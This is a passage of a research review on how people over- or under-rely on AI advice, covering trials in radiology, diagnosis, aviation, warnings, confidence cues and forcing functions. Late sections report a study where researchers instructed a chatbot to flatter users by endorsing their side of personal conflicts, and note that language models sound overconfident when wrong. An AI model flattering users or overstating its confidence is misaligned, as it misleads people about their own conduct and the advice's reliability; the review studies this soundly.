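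Other trials found smaller gaps between doctors with AI and AI alone. *From Tool to Teammate*, a follow-up to Goh and colleagues' trial, tested two ways for physicians to work with a customised GPT-4. Bentegeac and colleagues report that physicians scored 85% and 82% with the two methods, compared with 75% with conventional resources and 90% for the AI alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found no significant difference in performance between physicians with AI and the AI alone, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction.

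People can also outperform the AI that helps them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied the review of court rulings against defendants who had not responded to a claim. Reviewers with AI were generally more accurate than unaided reviewers or the AI alone. They followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of them. Overall, they gained more accuracy from the AI's right recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones.

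Underreliance was also the more common error in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AIs and were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they had first been right. But when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the teams gave up their own correct answers more than 10% of the time.

### Less careful checking

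People may check a system less when it is more accurate, which the calculations so far have not taken into account. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes earlier research in which people detected more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) found only partial support for this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Their 193 participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with help from an aid that was right in either 65% or 90% of trials. Participants with the more reliable aid trusted it more and made better use of its right advice, and overall they rejected wrong advice about as often as those with the less reliable aid. But among participants who saw the aid's detailed calculations, those with the more reliable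 aid rejected 65% of wrong recommendations, compared with 76% for those with the less reliable one.

Users can accept a larger share of wrong recommendations and still make fewer mistakes if they receive fewer wrong recommendations. Users who accept 24% of 35 wrong recommendations make about eight mistakes, while users who accept 35% of 10 make three or four.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, reports a field experiment in which less careful checking outweighed the benefit of better advice. In the experiment, 181 recruiters judged job applicants' mathematical ability from their CVs, with advice from an AI whose accuracy they knew. Recruiters whose AI was about 85% accurate spent less time on each CV and judged applicants less accurately than recruiters whose AI was about 75% accurate.

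Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which people check the AI's answer carefully only when they doubt it enough. They doubt a better AI less, so they check less and miss more of its remaining errors. In the model, a careful check always gives the right answer, so extra checking can never make a decision worse. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this excludes cases where the AI is more accurate than the person, as GPT-5 was in the kidney trial.

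Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides limited effort among projects. If the worker judges the AI accurately, a better AI improves overall results. If the worker overestimates it, they may cut back on effort so much that a better AI worsens results. If the worker underestimates it, a better AI still improves results, but more slowly.

A visible failure may restore people's attention only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained subtle defects. They fixed 12 of 24 such defects immediately after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. These are small numbers, but if the pattern is real, people will seldom be alert when supervising a system that rarely fails.

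Employers could pay people to keep checking, but *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that this can become extremely expensive if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final work. Suppose checking 100 outputs and correcting every error takes £50 worth of effort. If 10 outputs are wrong, checking produces 10 more right answers, so the employer must pay at least £5 per right answer to make checking worth the worker's effort, or £500 for all 100. If only one is wrong, the employer must pay at least £50 per right answer, or £5,000 in total. Paying people for each planted error they catch could cost much less, because the employer decides how many errors to plant.

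## How often do people follow AI advice that is wrong?

Researchers have planted errors in automated advice since the 1990s, and the results vary widely. In some experiments people followed most of the wrong advice, but the doctors in the kidney trial rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Automation bias in simulated cockpits

Much of the early work concerned aviation, where computers had taken over many of the pilots' monitoring tasks. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) divided automation bias into errors of commission (following wrong advice despite contrary evidence) and errors of omission (missing problems the aid did not flag).

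In one experiment, 80 students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes, but said the gauges and map were always right.

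The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave wrong instructions for six. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). They missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without the aid. Only one student with the aid followed none of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

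On average, these students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. But those who made more errors tended to agree that the aid let them hand over responsibility for watching the gauges and map.

In the 1999 paper, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events in a monitoring task, and students without it to about 84. Those with the aid got about 11 more right among the events it handled properly and about six fewer among the rest. The abstract says that students without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the unannounced events but not of all 100 events taken together.

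Professional pilots made errors of commission too. Aviation Today (2000) describes a simulation in which the cockpit display showed a false engine-fire message. The pilots had been reminded of five other signs of fire they could check. Nearly all shut down an engine, though they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

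*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps decide what care the patient needs next. Beside each image was a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. There was no such system, and the researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong. The first 10 were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

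| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The lead author, Thomas Dratsch, says he was surprised by the effect on highly experienced radiologists, who had more than 15 years of experience on average (*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023, a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher).

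The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust the tool. A tool that is wrong 30% of the time has less than a 3% chance of getting ten images in a row right, so a radiologist who checked those ten carefully could reasonably conclude that its error rate was lower than 30%. The error rate then rose without warning. Because every radiologist saw the same correct suggestions first, the experiment cannot show how much of the later overreliance they caused. Measuring that would require a second group whose first ten suggestions included some errors.

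The table does not directly show how often radiologists followed wrong advice. Inexperienced radiologists misrated 80% of the images that came with wrong suggestions, but they may sometimes have chosen a different wrong category from the one suggested. The radiologists also read no images without suggestions, so the gap between the columns combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from correct advice. If the inexperienced group would have been right 65% of the time without suggestions, wrong ones lowered their accuracy by 45 percentage points and correct ones raised it by 15.

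With a simulated tool, researchers can decide which outputs are wrong and how often, and can show that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice. The results are a poor guide to how many errors radiologists would accept at work, because a real tool's errors may be more or less obvious than invented ones, and no patient's care depended on these readings. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes similar points and describes an experiment in which physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount whether they thought the same wrong advice came from an AI or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to defer to advice.

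A team at the University of Nottingham has since tested a commercial tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with the tool marking suspicious areas. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 cases. On these, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently.

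The readers made more errors of omission with the tool, but they were more accurate with it on the cases where it raised a false alarm. In 14 cancer-free cases, the tool had marked an area as suspicious. The share of these cases that the readers correctly cleared (their specificity) was 21% without AI and 39% with it.

### Errors that people would have made anyway

A doctor whose diagnosis matches an AI's wrong suggestion may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a trial with a check for this, in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and generated possible diagnoses, but the doctors saw them in only 140.

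The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of those 140 consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 (57%). In the other consultations, where the suggestion was hidden, it was wrong 47 times, and the doctor's first diagnosis still matched it 19 times (40%). Most of the apparent overreliance may therefore have been doctors independently making the same mistake as the assistant. After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, showing the wrong suggestion raised agreement with it by 17 percentage points, but the uncertainty range ran from a 3-point fall to a 37-point rise.

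Overall, doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it. With the assistant, doctors did 44 points better in the hardest quarter of cases but 8 points worse in the easiest quarter. This contrast is probably exaggerated, because the researchers measured difficulty by how often doctors without the assistant had failed. A case on which a few of those doctors were unlucky would count as hard and then seem to improve with AI. The doctors also couldn't consult reference sources, which may have made the assistant look more useful than it would be in a real clinic. The paper lists the company that makes the assistant among its affiliations.

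### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

The doctors had to submit a diagnosis, but in ordinary life people can often decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether AI makes people less willing to do so. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could leave any question unanswered. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

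In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 3%. In an earlier version, where the model answered live, the figures were 36% and 6%. Across the pooled groups with no money at stake, 27.5% of responses were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. People were also more confident with AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake gave an average rating of 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

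The number of correct answers fell by two-thirds, so some people must have given wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. If the AI had only led people to give wrong answers instead of saying "I don't know", the number of correct answers would have stayed the same.

Three of the experiments also tested whether money made people more careful. Some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. The table shows the results of the experiment in which these participants could consult the AI and saw a reminder of the payments with every question.

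| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payments | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payments | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payments | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Participants with money at stake consulted the AI less often and gave more correct answers than other people with access to it. They could have avoided any loss by declining every question, but they still lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without AI.

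The advice affected people even when they did not seek it. When the AI's answers appeared automatically and no money was at stake, people declined to answer 1% of questions, compared with 35% without AI.

These results measure the harm from an AI that is almost always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test people using an AI that is usually right, when it can make sense for them to answer more questions. They gave the film questions to GPT-5.5 and other leading models, which were often correct, although all of them failed on the hardest question. The fall from 27.5% to 9.2% therefore does not estimate what happens when people consult a leading model.

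### Judging news after a month of AI help

If long use of AI weakens people's own judgment, they will be less able to correct the AI's errors. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested for this in 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

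The study cannot show how often people follow wrong advice, because it excluded the six of its 55 items that the chatbot misjudged. On the remaining items, participants were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot. They corrected their first judgment in 81% of the conversations where it was wrong and kept it in 99% of those where it was right.

Participants working without help were 15.3 points less accurate on new items at the end of the last session than at the end of the first. Almost all of the decline was on fake items. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a fall from before the study started, which is a different comparison. Accuracy at the start of each session, before participants used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance.

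Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness explains part of the larger fall. The study had no group that judged news for four weeks without a chatbot, so it can't separate these causes. About a quarter of participants thought they were getting better at spotting fake news.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a possible loss of skill among doctors in Poland. In the three months before their hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI. Changes in the patients or the season may account for some of the difference.

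### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that AI can help despite these risks comes from routine breast screening in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to reading with AI support. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%, which implies that most women in the AI group had one human reader instead of two.

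The 80.5% is a share of all cancers found at screening or before the next screening round. Cancers found between rounds numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the AI group was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

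Sensitivity and specificity describe the combined performance of radiologists and AI. The radiologists may have overlooked many of the cancers that the AI missed, as the readers in Nottingham did, and still have found more cancers overall because the AI pointed out others.

They also had far fewer opportunities to make that mistake. In the AI group, about 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer that was found at screening or before the next round, so the AI can have missed such a cancer in at most about 8 examinations per 1,000. In the Nottingham test, the AI missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases, or 233 per 1,000. Researchers include many AI errors in an experiment because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to see how people respond to them. They can then estimate what happens when the AI misses a cancer, but the experiment's overall results will look much worse than those of a screening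 program that uses the same tool.

A tool's design also affects how easily people can check its advice. A radiologist can look again at part of an image that a tool has marked, but checking an overall category or a diagnosis may take as much work as reaching one independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that this is one reason AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the explanation.

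Adding a person to the workflow does not guarantee a good result. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared AI and radiologists as first readers, with a radiologist as second reader in both cases. The AI wrongly flagged 28.5% of healthy cases and the radiologists 15.5%. The second reader's decisions were right 80.8% of the time after an AI and 85.0% after a radiologist. At the rate of cancer found in ordinary screening, the AI procedure would recall an estimated 208 women per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 168 when a radiologist reads first. In a second flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, pairs of students who shared an automated aid made about as many errors of omission and commission as students working alone.

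A system may also need adjustment in each new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI on about 116,000 past cases from Britain's National Health Service, where it found more cancers than the first human reader. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and had to recalibrate its threshold for flagging a case because the new data differed so much from the old.

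*Augmentation or erosion?* says that the 30% error rate in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is far above that of systems in clinical use. But it also describes a sepsis alarm that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later study found the alarm missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false.

### What makes wrong advice more persuasive

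Expertise usually helps people resist wrong AI advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of breast scans with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. Junior trainees chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For senior trainees, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

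*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* shows a similar pattern in nine readers of brain scans. On scans that the AI had falsely flagged, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI.

Both samples are small, and the experienced pilots and radiologists in the earlier experiments often followed wrong advice. The difference may be due to how obvious the errors were. The wrong risk estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, so a senior trainee who understood the case could easily see the conflict. Physicians with 20 hours of training in AI, a different kind of expertise, still reasoned less accurately when they received flawed advice.

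People also defer more when advice is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education. An explanation might make checking easier, or might only make a wrong answer more convincing. But people sometimes skip even easy checks. The students in the flight simulator followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although they could have caught every one by looking at a gauge or the map. They were busy with the joystick and had only ten seconds to respond before a gauge returned to normal.

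That suggests time pressure contributes, but the experiment did not vary it. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted an AI that made errors became less accurate and more confident. Neither time pressure nor payment for accuracy eliminated the effect, but this finding does not establish how much worse time pressure makes it.

An AI tool does less total harm when it is wrong less often. If the inexperienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues responded to correct and incorrect suggestions the same way at any error rate, they would rate about 62% of images correctly with a tool that is wrong 30% of the time, and 78% with one that is wrong 3% of the time. The gain could be smaller if they checked the more reliable tool less carefully.

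Early experience can mislead people even when every output they have seen was real. Suppose the hospital first uses its X-ray tool only on images from the fixed machine, where it is wrong 4% of the time. A doctor has a 44% chance of seeing no errors in the first 20 images. If the hospital later extends the tool to portable machines, the doctor will rely on that good record while reading outputs that are wrong 34% of the time.

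## Which interface designs raise reliance, and which make it more selective?

A hospital that uses an AI tool to read X-rays could label each X-ray with the tool's error rate for the type of machine that took it. It could also reword the tool's findings so that they all sound more confident. Either change might lead doctors to follow the tool more often, but only the label gives them a reason to accept some findings more readily than others.

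In a hypothetical case, a doctor who cannot read X-rays at all has to decide when to follow the tool. If every finding sounds equally confident, each one still has a 10% chance of being wrong. The new tone may persuade the doctor to accept more outputs, but the doctor will accept more wrong ones along with more right ones. With the labels, the doctor might accept 90% of outputs on images from the fixed machine and 50% on images from portable ones. Across 1,000 images, the doctor would accept about 84% of the right outputs and 63% of the wrong ones.

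Real doctors can also look at the image. A confident tone may lead them to accept an output on less evidence, but it doesn't add to that evidence. A design that gives users no information about a particular output can only help them tell correct outputs from incorrect ones by getting them to examine evidence they would otherwise have ignored.

### Designs that make all output more persuasive

*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of research on how people and AI work together, describes evidence that AI systems sound confident even when they are wrong, which makes their tone less informative. Language models in public use rarely express doubt unless asked, and when asked how confident they are, they tend to be far too confident. Experiments have linked confident wording to greater reliance and more mistakes. The evidence from medicine is weaker. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls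 it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias, but identifies no study that tested this directly.

The timing of an AI's recommendation also matters. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw the recommendation after deciding on their own. People who saw it first tended to anchor on it, shifting their own judgment towards it. The paper also cites advice to robot designers to avoid features that encourage people to think of robots as human. This advice is meant to prevent too much trust, but it isn't evidence of how much a human-like manner changes reliance.

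### A traffic light for medical advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a design that gives users information about each output. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on each. The researchers had put a clinically significant error into the advice for three cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured light.

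Under the trial plan registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models would each rate their confidence in the advice. The light would be red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from other companies, and the third was GPT-5.1 itself.

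Physicians who saw the accuracy figure and the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. This is good evidence that the design improved the physicians' reasoning, but the score does not measure how many wrong recommendations they accepted.

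The trial also cannot separate the effects of the two cues, because the same physicians saw both. ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy was the same for every case, so alone it could only have made physicians more or less careful overall. The light could direct their attention to the cases where the advice was wrong.

A light can also be wrong. Suppose doctors accept 40% of the wrong outputs from the hospital's X-ray tool. After the hospital adds a light, they accept 80% of wrong outputs when it is green and 10% when it is red. If the light is green for 30 of 100 wrong outputs, doctors accept 24 of those and 7 of the other 70, or 31 in total. If it is green for 90, they accept 73. With these numbers, the light reduces overreliance only if it is green for fewer than 43 of the 100 wrong outputs. Even a light that helps overall increases overreliance on the wrong outputs it marks green. In the first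 case, doctors accept 24 of those 30 outputs, but would have accepted about 12 without the light. A red light on a right output can lead doctors to reject good advice.

False green lights may be more common in practice than in the trial. Qazi and colleagues inserted the errors, and a model may detect an inserted error more easily than a mistake it would make itself. Models from different companies may also miss the same errors. Reserving green for complete confidence makes false green lights less likely, but it also gives more of the right advice an orange light, which is less helpful to a physician deciding whether to follow it.

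*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) provides some evidence that poor signals of uncertainty can do harm. In an exploratory study, 210 people judged an AI's confidence and accuracy in a puzzle task. Expressions of doubt influenced how confident the AI seemed and what people decided, but they were useful only at the right moments. The researchers also examined the model's own uncertainty estimates as a possible source of these signals, and found that they were imperfect and could do more harm than good.

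### Showing where a model is uncertain

Many language models can calculate a probability for each word they produce, so a designer can highlight the low-probability words. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again.

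One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. A third saw a disclaimer to verify the information. The fourth saw arguments for an answer but not the answer itself. About half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on these questions when it differed from their own.

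| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Answer not stated | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points. Acceptance of right advice also fell, by 14 points, though that drop could be due to chance. People who saw the highlighting seem to have become warier of the advice in general, without getting much better at telling when it was wrong. They also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the other three groups did.

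One reason may be that a low probability for a word does not necessarily mean the answer is doubtful. A model may split its probability between "large" and "big" while giving the right answer, or assign a high probability to every word in a wrong one. Participants knew the colours marked uncertainty, but not how the researchers had calculated it. Bo and colleagues suggest that more training might help people interpret the highlighting better.

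A display of uncertainty is more useful if people know what the system does well. A doctor who sees "70% confident" beside an X-ray finding needs to know whether such findings are right about 70% of the time, and whether that is better than the doctor's own record on similar images. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy next to the light, which gave them some of this guidance, and they improved. The people who saw highlighted words had no such guidance and did not improve. The tasks, participants and signals also differed, so researchers would have to test the same display with and without guidance to measure what it adds.

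The disclaimer did better than the highlighting on the logic questions. It reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 12 points without reducing acceptance of right advice. Because the disclaimer was the same for both, it could not show people which advice was wrong, but it may have worked by prompting them to check. It did not clearly improve results on the estimation task, where people could not count the beans.

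### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

Other experiments with warnings also had mixed results. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples. The right diagnosis depended on whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 samples and was wrong on 10, all of which had the same mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

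In the first experiment, 175 students received different information about the AI before they started. The table shows how often they misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| What students were told | Errors with the AI | Later errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |

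Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise the risk of error than the rate of success. Their data support giving people some information about errors, but the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. Even the difference between the first and last groups was statistically clear only in the second half of the work with the AI.

All three groups made few errors on the other samples, so the warning led students to accept less wrong advice without making them noticeably worse at using right advice. Students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy gave the most accurate estimate of its error rate afterwards (22%, compared with a true rate of 17%), yet they followed more of its wrong recommendations than the other students did. Knowing roughly how often an AI fails is evidently not enough to make people catch its failures.

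In the second experiment, 198 adults saw either a general statement that AI can reduce human error or the same statement with a warning that AI can also be biased and wrong. Those who saw the warning misclassified about 17% of the samples on which the AI was wrong, compared with about 30% for the others. A third experiment added a group that worked without the AI. The warning again helped somewhat, but people with the AI still made more errors than people without it.

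A warning had no detectable effect in a trial by Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. In the trial, 186 medical students read three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, they saw an argument for the other, presented as ChatGPT's. Some also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

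This trial leaves open whether warnings reduce overreliance. Kiyak and colleagues wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so students who switched were not accepting clearly wrong advice. Students also followed little of the advice even without a warning, which left little room for a reduction. Finally, the results are compatible with the warning having either halved or doubled the odds of a switch.

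The two sets of results are consistent if warnings mainly prompt people to check the advice. Vicente and Matute's participants could find the right answer by looking at the picture, but the medical students could not settle an ambiguous case by rereading it. No experiment has yet confirmed this explanation by giving the same warning with both easy-to-check and hard-to-check advice.

Warnings may also change what people think of an AI more than they change its influence on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied 2,610 people who discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner that identified the chatbot as AI. For a third group, the banner added that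 the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For a fourth, it also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The warning about agreement lowered trust in the chatbot's moral qualities by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11, and made people less inclined to use it again. But none of the labels clearly affected how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

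The gap between the label's effects on trust and on influence may be smaller than it looks. The fall in trust was small. With the warning about agreement, people's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 standard deviations, and the uncertainty range included a fall of 0.19, about as large as the fall in moral trust. Still, people running an assurance program who looked only at trust ratings could conclude that the label protected users from flattery, when there is no good evidence that it did. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend changing the chatbot's behaviour as well, for instance by having it ask questions before it takes the user's side.

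### Making people think first

Designers can add cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that interrupt quick, habitual decisions and make people think about the case. They were used in medicine before AI, in the form of checklists and pauses before a final diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues adapted the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people.

Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and reasons appeared immediately, and one version also gave a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. The percentage made no detectable difference. The researchers compared these designs with three kinds of forcing:

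- people had to answer before they saw the suggestion, and could then change their answer
- people had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion
- people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with forcing. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% of the time with forcing. People without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing removed less than half of the harm from wrong advice. The three kinds of forcing did about equally well.

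Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that forcing reduced accuracy from about 72% to 67% on questions where the suggestion was correct. With forcing, people seem to have caught more of the wrong suggestions but made less use of the correct ones.

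Users rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), though they did not find the task harder. Average ratings for trust and liking were slightly lower with forcing, but the differences could be due to chance. Both ratings clearly fell among people who enjoy demanding mental work, who also gained the most from forcing. A company that chose its design by user ratings would probably have rejected forcing, even though it helped people catch more errors.

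Having people answer first may also make them hold on to their own mistakes. This might explain why doctors in the kidney trial often kept wrong answers that GPT-5 could have corrected. But everyone in the AI group answered first, so the trial cannot show whether the order caused this.

Later tests of forcing have given different results for different tasks. The unstated answers in the experiment by Bo and colleagues were a form of forcing, because people had to work out what the AI was recommending. On the logic questions, this reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 19 points and of right advice by 8, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. On the estimation task, people had to do the last step of the AI's calculation themselves. The share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%, and the share who moved towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%. People spent nearly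 twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken over their first estimate, and some may have decided the calculation was not worth the effort.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may most need a prompt to check the recommendations.

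Reliance also depends on what the interface asks people to think about. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, others considered how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort. Adding the second exercise brought no further benefit and may have made things worse. Yet participants thought the second exercise was more helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to which design worked.

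Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most demanding steps only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The hospital could ask doctors to record their own reading before they see the tool's output, but only for X-rays from portable machines. That would add work on 200 of every 1,000 images, and those 200 account for 68 of the tool's 100 errors.

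## Do explanations help users tell right advice from wrong?

The hospital's redesigned screen puts a sentence of explanation under each result, such as "Pneumonia likely, because of a cloudy area in the lower left lung." A doctor who looks there and sees nothing cloudy has caught an error faster than they would have by searching the whole image. People who want AI systems to explain their results usually hope that the reasons will give users something to check in this way.

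An explanation can also influence someone who never checks it. The doctor may see a specific, well-phrased sentence, conclude that the tool is competent, and accept the result without looking at the lung. This can happen whether the result is right or wrong.

People should accept wrong advice less often if they use explanations to check it, but they should accept both right and wrong advice more often if they treat explanations as a sign of competence.

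### More acceptance, whether the advice is right or wrong

By 2020, several studies had reported that people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that in eight of these studies, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 75% of the time with the AI and its explanations, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. This weakens the evidence because even an explanation that nobody reads can raise people's accuracy if it leads them to follow such an AI more often.

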